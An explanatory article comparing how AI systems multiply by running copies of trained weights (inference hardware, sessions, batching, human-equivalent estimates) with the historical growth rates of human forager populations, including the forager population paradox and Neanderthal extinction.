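# AI population growth through copying compared with human demographic expansion

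## The comparison, and how a trained AI is copied

Human populations grow through birth and upbringing, whereas a company can train an AI system once and then run as many copies as its computer chips allow. Economists and forecasters compare the two kinds of growth to judge how much work AI could do. Writers on AI risk use the comparison to judge whether AI systems could come to outnumber people, and what would follow if they did.

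Raising and educating a capable adult takes about two decades, and each child has to be taught from the beginning, even skills the parents already have. An AI system goes through the long and costly part, training, only once. According to *Train once, deploy many*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run it. Every copy has the original's full skill from the moment it starts. The developer can therefore spread the cost of training over all the copies, and can spend far more on one model than anyone could spend on one person's education.

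Writers on AI risk often cite humans and chimpanzees as evidence of what an advantage in intelligence can do. The two lineages split some six or seven million years ago, and humans now decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. But the human advantage spread only as fast as humans reproduced, over tens of thousands of years. If copying works as described, an AI with a similar advantage could spread much faster, provided that someone has the chips to run it.

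Published estimates of how many AI copies could be run range from millions to hundreds of millions. In the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky calculated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* a powerful AI whose training hardware could run millions of instances, each able to work on its own unrelated task. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use the supply of chips to estimate that about two years' production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Karnofsky's figure is perhaps a hundred times Amodei's, and all three depend on what counts as a copy and what a copy needs in order to run.

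### Weights, tokens and instances

A model is a trained AI system. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, a very long list of numbers that chips multiply with the incoming text. During training, the developer's software adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs, and the developer then saves the list to a file. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights in an 805-gigabyte file (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FlashBoot*), small enough to store on a good laptop.

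Inference means running the finished model to do work. A language model handles text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word, and writes them one at a time. To produce each new token, the chips pass the previous token through every layer of the model, taking account of all the text so far. A thousand tokens therefore take roughly a thousand steps in sequence, and *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that the time grows with the length of the text no matter how much hardware could work in parallel.

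Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, which are single operations such as a multiplication or an addition. Each weight used requires two FLOP per token. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Processing a token therefore takes about 64 billion FLOP, plus the operations needed to take the earlier text into account.

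An instance is one running session of a model, with its own task and working memory. Li and Bye define an agent almost identically, as one continuously running session. But engineers often use "instance" to mean a group of chips with one set of weights loaded on it. Erdil (2025) uses the word this way in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, as does Epoch AI when it writes of a few dozen chips per instance. Such a group can serve hundreds of sessions at once, so a reader who confuses the two meanings can misjudge the size of an AI population by a factor of hundreds.

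### Copying the file, loading it, opening a session

People speak of "copying an AI" when they mean any of three acts, and the costs of these have little in common.

A model's weights can be copied like any other file. At five gigabytes per second, which good storage can reach, copying the 805 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes under three minutes, and the only expense is disk space. But a copy that sits on a disk does no work, so a million of them would add nothing to the AI population.

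Loading the weights onto more chips adds capacity, but it takes hardware. The weights have to sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, because the chips read them at every step. Zhu and colleagues, engineers at Scitix.AI, loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto machines with four Nvidia chips each, putting 217 gigabytes on each chip. Existing software took 45 to 117 seconds, although the connection could have moved the data in little more than one second. The rest was overhead, because the weights were stored in tens of thousands of separate pieces and the software handled them one at a time.

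Zhu and colleagues put the weights into one unbroken block and passed it along a chain of machines, each reading from the one before, so that no single machine had to supply all the others. This produced eight more copies in about 0.32 seconds. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a related method for Huawei's Ascend chips, in which one running engine broadcasts its weights to as many as 32 others. The supply of chips therefore limits the spread of a model much more than loading time does. Those eight copies occupied 32 chips, which somebody had to build, house and power beforehand.

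Starting another session on weights already loaded on a machine needs no new hardware if the machine has spare memory and processing time. This happens whenever someone starts a new conversation with a chatbot. Li and Bye's millions of agents are sessions like this, so the size of an AI population depends heavily on how many sessions a machine can run at once.

### How one machine serves many sessions

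Work in a session has two stages. During prefill, the chips process the starting text (instructions, documents, earlier messages) in parallel. During decoding, they produce the reply token by token. Both stages fill the KV ("keys and values") cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so the chips don't have to recompute them at each step. The cache is the session's working memory, and it grows with each token of input or output.

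The sessions can share one set of weights, because inference uses the weights without changing them. Only the caches have to be separate. Hence:

*memory needed = weights + (number of sessions × memory per session)*

Suppose a hypothetical machine has 20 terabytes of memory and runs a model whose weights fill 1 terabyte, with each session using another 10 gigabytes. The remaining 19 terabytes can hold 1,900 sessions that share those weights. If each session needed its own copy of the weights, the machine could hold only 19.

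The amount of text that fits in 10 gigabytes depends on the model's design. Erdil puts the cache at about 360 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 2 and about 60 for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache. Ten gigabytes would hold about 28,000 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and about 167,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

Real machines are close to the invented one. Epoch AI lists 20.7 terabytes of HBM for a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The weights of Kimi K2.6 would take up half a terabyte of that. Epoch AI calculates about 280 megabytes of cache for a session that starts from 8,000 tokens. With those figures, the formula gives about 72,000 sessions. If each session grew to a million tokens, with the same amount of cache per token, fewer than 600 would fit.

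Sessions have been getting longer. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that commercial inference is now dominated by long sessions with many turns, the kind in which an AI agent writes software and calls on other programs. Their benchmark covers contexts of up to a million tokens. Such an agent goes over the same material turn after turn. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, gives 7.3 trillion tokens for agents on the model marketplace OpenRouter against 1.4 trillion for humans, and describes the agents as mostly rereading. If the cache is kept, the chips don't have to process that text again. In the agent traffic that Quilici and colleagues use, more than 95 percent of what the servers need is already cached. However, a waiting session's cache continues to take up memory unless the operator moves it to a slower and cheaper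 store.

For this reason, counting chips by computing power alone gives a rough estimate of how many instances they can serve. Forecasters often convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. This conversion misses differences in memory. The later H200 has 76 percent more memory than the H100, according to Epoch AI's data on chip shipments. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) adds memory and the communication between chips to the comparison. The supply of HBM also limits how many chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye begin their estimate with projected HBM shipments.

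### Many slow instances or fewer fast ones

The 72,000 sessions that fit in the rack's memory would also have to share its processing time. Reading the weights from memory is slow compared with the arithmetic that follows, but the model can compute the next token for many sessions from a single reading. Engineers call such a group of sessions a batch.

Erdil works out the simplest case, a single chip and short texts, in which every weight takes part in every token:

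*time per token = the larger of pN/W and 2Ns/C*

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, W the bytes the chip can read from memory per second, s the number of sessions in the batch and C the chip's FLOP per second. The term pN/W is the time taken to read the weights, which is the same for any number of sessions. The term 2Ns/C is the time taken to do the arithmetic, which grows with every session. The two are equal when s = pC/2W, regardless of the model's size. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on two-byte numbers and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so the two times are equal at about 300 sessions. Adding sessions up to that number doesn't slow the others, but beyond it the chip's total output stays flat and each added session slows all the others.

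Epoch AI carried out a fuller calculation for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, which have less memory than the GB300, running Kimi K2.6. Each session takes in 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. A full round for *s* sessions takes either 1.5*s* milliseconds or 869 + 0.5*s* milliseconds, whichever is longer. A few values show the trade-off:

| Sessions at once | Seconds for each to finish its 1,000 tokens | Tokens per second, each session | Tokens per second, whole rack |
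|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 8,700 | 13 | 77 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 | 35 | 667,000 |

Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest pace that users accept. At that pace, the rack runs more than twenty times as many instances as at the turning point of 870, but does no more work in total. With 25,000 tokens of input, the turning point drops to about 130.

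These figures assume an ideal machine, and real hardware is slower. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs on actual hardware, which lowered the rack's estimated output to about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for about 11,000 sessions at the slowest acceptable pace. The fit also added a delay of 5 milliseconds per step for communication between chips and similar losses. If each step yields one token, that delay alone keeps every session below 200 tokens per second, so sessions run this way cannot reach the high speeds in the upper rows of the table.

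The hardware industry treats this trade-off as routine. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains it to buyers as a choice between serving many clients at once, which gets the most out of a chip, and answering each client faster. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* publishes charts of total output against speed per user. The number of AIs is therefore a poor guide to how much work they can do unless the speed of each instance is also known.

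An owner also can't pool a large number of chips to run one extremely fast instance. Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time needed to read the weights, since each chip holds a smaller share. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and those delays grow with the number of chips. Erdil shows that beyond a certain group size, adding chips slows a session down, so the limit holds even for an operator who doesn't care about cost. He calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, runs fastest on a group of 24 H100 chips, at 152 tokens per second.

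A technique called speculative decoding can roughly double the speed at a given cost. A small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in a single pass. This speedup is useful, but it is far smaller than the increase in the number of instances that a thousand extra chips can provide. A large stock of chips is therefore suited to running many instances at moderate speed.

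### What a copy inherits and what it lacks

Every instance starts from the same weights, so it has everything training produced, including knowledge of languages, programming and medicine, as well as any faults. A child inherits a capacity to learn but very little of what the parents know. Whether one instance does as much work as one person depends on the task and the instance's speed.

An instance does not have access to what other instances have learned in their own sessions. Suppose one instance spends a day on a company's accounting software and discovers why the monthly report keeps failing. The discovery is stored in that session's working memory and does not change the weights, so an instance that starts a minute later on the same chips will have to find the fault again.

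The least resource-intensive way for one AI instance to share a finding with others is to write it down. Other instances can take in the note as part of their starting text, which uses some processing and cache in each of them, but they get only what the note contains. An operator can also copy the instance's working memory, so that two instances continue from the same point with the same experience. After that they run separately, and neither has access to what the other learns.

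The more thorough remedy is further training, after which the developer sends the changed weights to the running machines. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports that earlier methods took tens to hundreds of seconds to do this for trillion-weight models, while its own takes 1.3 seconds because 256 training chips write directly into the memory of 128 inference chips. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes of weights to six serving engines after every training step. Transferring the data takes about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, but gathering, converting and loading the weights takes up most of the update time, and the engines stop producing text until the update is finished.

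Both systems are used for reinforcement learning, in which instances attempt tasks and the software adjusts the weights according to the results. They show that new weights can reach many machines within seconds, but not that a developer can turn one session's discovery into better weights nearly that quickly. The developer first has to make training material from the discovery, run the training and check that other skills have not suffered. When this succeeds, every instance that runs on the new weights has the skill at once, without being taught individually.

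## How fast human populations grow

A human population grows when births outnumber deaths. If the yearly surplus stays the same fraction of the population, growth is exponential:

*N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)*

Here N₀ is the number of people at the start, t the time in years and r the growth rate per year. The population has doubled when e^(rt) equals 2, which happens after ln(2)/r, or about 0.693/r, years. At 1 percent a year the doubling time is 69 years, and at 3 percent it is 23. Given two counts of the same population, r is ln(N(t)/N₀) divided by the number of years between them.

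Human populations can grow much faster than they did for most of their history. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, calculate that 100 people multiplying at 1 percent a year would reach 7.5 billion in under two thousand years. Many of the forager groups that anthropologists visited in the twentieth century were growing at least that fast. Yet after some 200,000 years in which everyone lived by hunting and gathering, the world held perhaps 4 to 10 million people. A comparison with AI therefore has to specify whether it uses the possible rate or the historical one.

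### Births, survival and the length of a generation

To a good approximation, two quantities fix the growth rate:

*r ≈ ln(R₀)/T*

The net reproduction rate, R₀, is the average number of daughters a newborn girl will bear, counting girls who die before having any. The population doubles every generation, a period of length T, if R₀ is 2, and stays the same size if R₀ is 1.

Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) compiled the figures that go into R₀ for four forager groups in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*. Women have their first child at 19.7 years on average and their last at 39, with about 41 months between births when the earlier child survives. This allows six or seven births, and the hunter-gatherer average in Gurven and Davison's data is 6.2. Roughly half the babies are girls, so a woman who lives through her childbearing years has about three daughters. Only 60 percent of forager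 children live to 15, so about 1.8 of those daughters reach that age, and deaths among young women lower the average further. A population growing by 1.1 percent a year, the hunter-gatherer mean, needs an R₀ of only about 1.35 if a generation lasts 27 years.

That generation length comes from genetic data. Older parents pass on more new mutations to their children, and in a different mix of types. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in 1,247 Icelandic families with known parental ages, then applied it to 25.3 million genetic variants whose dates of origin other researchers had estimated. The estimated average age at conception over the 250,000 years was 26.9 years, give or take 3.4, with averages of 30.7 for fathers and 23.2 for mothers. For the ancestors of present-day Europeans and Asians, the long-run average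 was only 20 to 21 years.

The method assumes that changes in parental age explain the changes in the mix of mutations. *Limited role of generation time changes in driving the evolution of the mutation spectrum in humans* (2023) tests this assumption and finds that parental age explains little of the change. The estimate of 27 years is still plausible, because forager women reach the middle of their childbearing years at about 29. An error of a few years also has only a modest effect on growth. With R₀ at 1.35, cutting the generation from 27 years to 21 raises annual growth from 1.1 to 1.4 percent.

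The formula also gives a rough upper limit on growth. Among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, women who live through their childbearing years have 9.2 births on average, or about 4.5 daughters. If all those daughters survived to have as many children, the population would grow by about 5.6 percent a year and double every 12 years. The actual Tsimane rate, 3.8 percent, is the highest in Gurven and Davison's sample.

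### What a forager child costs

Every new person has to eat for years before contributing much food. Kaplan and colleagues drew on field studies of three groups, the Ache and Hiwi of South America and the Hadza of Tanzania. Researchers weighed the food that Ache and Hiwi of each age brought in, and estimated it for Hadza women and children from samples of foraging time and the yield of food patches. In all three groups, children ate more than they produced until their mid- to late teens. By age 15, they had eaten more than 25 percent of the food they could expect to eat in a lifetime but had acquired less than 5 percent of the food they could expect to acquire. Adults supplied the difference, which in a stable population is at least a fifth of a lifetime's food per child, and also fed the children who died before 15.

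Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, turned this dependence into a limit on population growth. A society can sustain a growth rate r only if

*Σ p(t) × y(t) × e^(−rt) ≥ 0*

where the sum runs over all ages t, p(t) is the chance of living to age t, and y(t) is the food energy a person of that age produces beyond their own needs. For children y(t) is negative. The last factor is there because a growing population has few old people compared with its young. At 1 percent growth, there were 67 births forty years ago for every 100 now; at 3 percent, there were only 30. Fast growth therefore leaves fewer experienced adults to feed each child, and the later in life people start to produce a surplus, the lower the growth rate the group can afford.

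Newer evidence suggests that children need less food from adults than earlier estimates implied. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children and Parents* (Hagen, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers followed Hadza children on foraging trips, instead of weighing only the food they brought back to camp. The children ate much of what they found before returning, and they often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs. Across 28 societies, children's foraging returns rose roughly in line with age. They reached adult levels by adolescence for fruit and fish, but took longer for game and for tubers, which are hard to dig out.

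Hagen then simulated forager families whose children arrive every three or four years. The parents face a pronounced food deficit in midlife, when several children depend on them at once. Older children's foraging, an end to childbearing around age 38, and help from grandparents can together cover this deficit. Even on this more generous view of children's contributions, a family needs food from people other than the parents.

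Hunting takes longer to learn than picking fruit, though perhaps not as long as anthropologists once thought. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. The statistically average hunter reaches peak skill at 33 but already has 89 percent of it at 18, and doesn't drop below that level until after 56. The peak age varies between sites, from 24 to 45.

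These figures measure skill, which only partly determines how much food a hunter brings home, so they do not directly show when a young forager starts to produce a surplus. They are also least reliable for the young. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (2022) reports that only 7 percent of the observations came from people under 20. Together, the studies suggest that foragers become self-supporting sometime in their teens, earlier where food is easy to collect, and do a full adult's work by about 20.

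### Birth spacing in humans and chimpanzees

Women have children closer together than other apes do, even though human children stay dependent for longer. In Kaplan and colleagues' figures, chimpanzees give birth again 66.7 months after having an infant that survives, compared with 41.3 months for forager women. Chimpanzees nurse for about five years and foragers for two and a half. A weaned chimpanzee finds its own food, but other people help feed a weaned human child, so the mother can have another baby years before the first can feed itself.

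Counting births that follow an infant's death reduces humans' advantage in birth spacing, because a mother who loses an infant soon conceives again and chimpanzees lose more infants. With these births included, Gurven and Davison find an average gap between births of 4.2 years for chimpanzees and 3.7 for hunter-gatherers. Chimpanzees also start giving birth earlier, at about 14. A female chimpanzee who lived through all her fertile years would have 7.3 births, more than the average of 6.0 for the ten human societies in the sample.

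Human populations grow faster than chimpanzee populations mainly because humans survive longer. Only 35 percent of chimpanzees reach age 15, compared with 60 percent of forager children. Chimpanzees who reach that age can expect to live another 15 years, compared with 39 for humans.

Growth rates among the five wild chimpanzee groups in Gurven and Davison's study vary too much to give a typical figure. The Ngogo group in East Africa was growing by 3.3 percent a year, as fast as some of the fastest-growing human groups, while the Taï group in West Africa was shrinking by 9.6 percent after Ebola and respiratory disease.

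### Measured growth rates

Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates to make rough estimates of how populations without written records grew or shrank. Larger populations leave behind more datable material, so the number of dates from a period should rise and fall with the population. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, added up 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, spreading each over the range of years it might represent and correcting for the greater loss of older material. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the total grew exponentially at 0.041 percent a year. Other researchers' data from Australia, Europe and North America as a whole gave similar results.

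Anthropologists who live with a group can instead record births and deaths by age and calculate the growth rate from them. The table lists both kinds of estimate alongside figures from tax records and world totals.

| Population | Method | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several continents, most of the past 12,000 years | Radiocarbon dates | 0.04% | about 1,700 years | Zahid and colleagues |
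| World, 7,000 to 500 years ago | Estimated totals (4 million to 425 million) | 0.07% | about 960 years | Gurven and Davison |
| Ju/'hoansi, southern Africa | Births and deaths by age | 0.17% | about 410 years | Gurven and Davison |
| Five hunter-gatherer groups, average | Births and deaths by age | 1.1% | about 62 years | Gurven and Davison |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Births and deaths by age | 3.8% | about 18 years | Gurven and Davison |
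| World, 1800 to 2019 | Estimated totals (1 billion to 7.5 billion) | 0.9% | about 75 years | Calculated from the two works above |
| Sámi, northern Europe, growth periods in the 16th to 18th centuries | Tax records | 1–3% | 23 to 69 years | Tallavaara and Jørgensen |

The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s. By the time Zahid and colleagues wrote, it had fallen to about 1 percent a year, close to the average for hunter-gatherers.

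Growth rates for single groups are less exact than they look. For the Agta of the Philippines, Gurven and Davison calculate 0.5 percent a year from births and deaths, while head counts from 1950 and 1965 give 1.4 percent. These rates give doubling times of about 140 and 50 years.

Researchers also disagree about whether farming sped growth up. Zahid and colleagues found the same 0.04 percent among early European farmers and among the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado, and concluded that farming made no lasting difference. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found faster growth after farming arrived, both in radiocarbon dates and in the share of young skeletons in cemeteries. The two findings are compatible if the increase was temporary. Zahid and colleagues allow that births may have risen before deaths caught up, in which case growth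 would have sped up for a while and then returned to its old pace. *A model of long-term population growth with an application to Central West Argentina* (2024) describes a similar pattern, in which expansion over thousands of years alternates with recessions lasting centuries.

### The forager population paradox

The average hunter-gatherer rate in the table is more than 25 times the radiocarbon rate. Foragers today multiply at a pace their ancestors cannot have sustained, a mismatch anthropologists call the forager population paradox.

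Very small changes in births or deaths would move a population off a growth rate as low as 0.04 percent. Zahid and colleagues calculate that sustaining this rate takes 4.11 births per woman if people survive as well as modern hunter-gatherers do. With 4.15 births, the rate would double. For growth to stay so close to zero for thousands of years, something must push the population back whenever it departs from balance.

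Using birth and death rates from ten small-scale societies, Gurven and Davison first calculated how far everyday conditions would have to worsen to stop population growth. If mortality stayed the same, the average woman would have to have 3.8 children instead of 6.0. Only 7 of 75 comparable societies without birth control averaged fewer than four. If birth rates stayed the same, life expectancy at birth would have to fall from about 35 years to 21. In the fastest-growing groups it would have to fall below 20, lower than in any human population on record.

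Random variation between good and bad years also slows long-run growth, but it would have to be 32 times as large as the differences observed between societies to stop the average hunter-gatherer group from growing. Catastrophes such as epidemics, famines and wars limit growth more effectively. Gurven and Davison simulated disaster years in which child mortality rises fivefold and adult mortality twentyfold. One such year in every 110 would keep the slow-growing Ju/'hoansi population steady, while the Tsimane would need one every four years. In an interview for UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox*, Gurven said that several of these groups are known to have had no huge catastrophe in the past century.

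A combination of lower fertility, higher mortality and disasters better explains why hunter-gatherer populations grew so slowly. If women have five children instead of six and everyday mortality is 20 percent higher, a severe disaster every 120 years, rather than every 21, is enough to keep the average group from growing over the long term. In 117 epidemics that followed contact with outsiders in the Amazon region, about 30 percent of the people died on average, a share similar to that in the harshest simulations. Many of the affected groups were growing again within a decade. Gurven and Davison therefore describe humans as a colonizing species, able to fill empty land quickly and recover from collapse.

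Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, doubt that the two rates measure the same thing. They used a computer model in which foragers multiply, deplete their food and decline in cycles of 50 to 100 years, with growth of 0.4 to 3 percent in the good phases. From the model's output they drew 5,000 simulated radiocarbon dates and analysed them as an archaeologist would. The resulting curve followed the long-run average and showed almost none of the cycles. On this account, the 0.04 percent rate measures how fast the land's capacity to feed people grew, and has little to do with how many children women had. Tallavaara and Jørgensen therefore warn against calculating births per woman from that rate, which Zahid and colleagues do.

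Tax records provide evidence from a real population, the Sámi, from the 1550s onward, when many still lived by hunting. The number of taxpayers rose by 1 to 3 percent a year for decades and then collapsed. One crash, between 1577 and 1590, followed raids in a war between Russia and Sweden. Another, around 1650, came after rapid growth, and officials of the time wrote of scarce game and hunger. These growth rates are as high as those of twentieth-century foragers, which is evidence against the idea that modern medicine and peace alone explain recent growth. Pacification did help some groups, such as the Hadza, who benefited when colonial rule stopped herders from invading their land.

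One explanation is that sudden disasters combined with harder lives usually stopped growth, and the other is that a limited food supply did. Both imply that populations grew in bursts and then fell back. The best estimate of how fast people can multiply when food and safety allow is therefore 1 to 4 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 to 70 years. The radiocarbon rate is the net growth rate after the setbacks.

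### Did numbers decide the contest with the Neanderthals?

The replacement of the Neanderthals is the obvious case for asking whether one kind of intelligent being displaced another through greater numbers. Neanderthals had disappeared from western Eurasia by about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans arrived there. The archaeologists Paul Mellars and Jennifer French argued in 2011 that the newcomers had become about ten times as numerous as the Neanderthals before them. Tamara Dogandžić and Shannon McPherron disputed the method behind that figure in 2013. More stone tools at a site can mean more people, but they can also mean that people stayed longer or threw tools away sooner, so the tenfold ratio is best treated as a disputed estimate.

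Even if it is right, it doesn't explain why modern humans became so numerous. If two populations start at the same size and one grows just 0.1 percentage points a year faster, it will be ten times as large as the other in about 2,300 years, or in about 230 years if the difference is 1 point. Better tools, a broader diet or slightly safer childhoods could produce such a difference. Modern humans' larger population would then be a result of some other advantage, even if it later became an advantage itself.

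A small population can also die out without a rival. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) uses two models of Neanderthal populations that were already small before modern humans arrived. The models include inbreeding, chance swings in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are the losses a sparse population suffers when, for example, its members struggle to find mates. The results indicate that small population size alone might account for the extinction, even if Neanderthals matched modern humans in intellect and culture and never competed with them.

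*Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain) Support A Role of Inbreeding in Neandertal Extinction* (2019) reports signs of inbreeding in the bones of a Neanderthal group from Spain. But one family cannot show how common inbreeding was across a continent, or whether it caused the Neanderthals' decline.

In another model, from *Living on the edge* (2019), the Neanderthals die out in under 2,000 years when survival among the youngest children drops by less than 1.5 percent, and in 10,000 years when it drops by 0.4 percent. When infant survival drops by 10 percent, as it might after a new disease arrives, they die out much faster than the archaeological record suggests they did. A slight, lasting disadvantage therefore fits the evidence better than a massacre or a plague.

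These models show that a small population was fragile, but they don't show that a large one defeated it. Vaesen and colleagues' models don't require a competitor. Gurven and Davison cite evidence that rapid growth helped modern humans outcompete Neanderthals in western Europe, but the two groups may also have differed in skill, diet and social life, and they interbred. As a precedent for AI, the case supports the idea that a sustained difference in growth can matter a great deal. It gives little help in separating the effect of numbers from the effect of ability, because nobody can repeat the encounter with equal numbers.

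### Skills that spread faster than births

Human abilities spread through learning from neighbours as well as through births. Archaeologists studying the spread of farming therefore distinguish between demic diffusion, in which farmers have many children who settle new land, and cultural diffusion, in which foragers take up farming. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion in the spread of the Neolithic in Scandinavia* (2018) tries to separate the two with a model that takes the farmers' growth rate as an input. If farming spread faster than births and migration can explain, learning must have made up the difference.

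The Sámi went through both processes. In 1605, a reindeer owner in northern Norway or Finland had about ten animals at most and used them mainly for transport and as hunting decoys. By the end of that century, large-scale herding was taking hold in northern Norway among people whose great-grandparents had been hunters. At about the same time, peasant settlers began moving into Sámi territory in northern Finland. A century later, most of the Sámi there had merged into the farming population, so the number of farmers had grown by conversion as well as by birth.

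A skill can spread much faster through teaching than from parents to children. Suppose one person invents a better fishing net, and everyone who can make it teaches one other person each year. After ten years, about a thousand people can make the net. If the skill passed only from parents to children in a population growing by 3 percent a year, it would take about 230 years to reach that many.

Teaching is quick because the pupils are already adults. Someone who has fished for twenty years may need only a few days to learn to use a new net, but other people had to raise that person first. A skill can spread to everyone alive within a generation or less. After that, the number of people who have it can grow only as fast as the population.

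## What counts as one human-equivalent AI

A census of people counts heads, and the total is a fair guide to how much work the population can do, because adults differ only so much in speed and working hours. A count of running AI instances is a much worse guide, since the same chips can run a few fast sessions or many slow ones. Forecasters who want to compare AI with a workforce therefore convert AI work into human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one person's work over the same period, on tasks the AI can do. The conversion is a division:

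*human-equivalents = AI work per day ÷ one person's work per day*

Comparing AI and human populations requires a common unit, but no unit suits every kind of work. Forecasters have used the computation needed to match a brain, the number of words or tokens a person processes in a day, and the number of tokens a model needs to finish a task that takes a person an hour. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It published enough of its calculations to apply all three units to the same chips, which gives estimates ranging from about 100,000 to about 80 million.

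### What OpenAI's chips could produce in a day

Epoch AI used press reports about OpenAI's spending on computers to estimate that the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, give or take 300,000, and used some 44 percent of them, or about 480,000, for inference. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on one-byte numbers, so those 480,000 could in theory perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed that real servers reach 5 to 30 percent of the maximum, and settled on about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

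To convert this computing power into tokens, Epoch AI had to guess the size of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, because the company had not published it. Epoch AI's guess was that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token. At two FLOP per weight, a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips could produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Usage figures offered a check. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and that growth suggested about 4 billion by September. Assuming 4,000 tokens per message, and adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the model, gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two calculations into a median of 19 trillion. Google reported that its own models processed 980 trillion tokens a month that July, more than 30 trillion a day,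 but this count may include text the models only read.

The rest of the estimate depends on how much of this output equals one person's day.

### Brain computation

Comparing computers with brains is an old way to forecast AI. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil tried to predict when hardware would match the brain's computing power, while accepting that the software would still have to be created. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating that power. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Another starts with the computation machines need to approximate the function of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to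 set an upper limit. The fourth, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, is based on how much information moves within the brain.

In "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?" (2020), Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent.

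A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 24 hours. Dividing OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP by this gives about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's compute alone gives answers from about 1,200 to about 12 million. If a brain ran at 10²¹ FLOP per second, all of OpenAI's inference chips could not match one brain.

The larger difficulty is that Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given software as good as the brain's. He warns against reading the figure as the brain's unique "equivalent" in FLOP, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. GPT-5 is different software, with different strengths and computing needs, so dividing its computing budget by a brain's doesn't show how much work it would do. The division is more useful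 for a hypothetical future AI that runs about as efficiently as a brain.

Carlsmith also assumes that memory is plentiful. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that the connection strengths in his brain simulation would have filled 10,000 terabytes, about the memory of 480 of the GB300 racks described earlier. He did not have that much, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A model that can match a brain may need much less memory than a simulation of one, but a count based on FLOP alone does not account for memory.

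### Words and tokens per day

Epoch AI rejected the obvious alternative, comparing a model's output with the words a person speaks or writes, because people think far more than they say or write. Few people write much in a day, and even someone who typed without pause for eight hours at 50 words a minute would produce only about 32,000 tokens. By that standard, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's output from nearly 600 million such typists.

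It instead used the speed of thought, which it estimated at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

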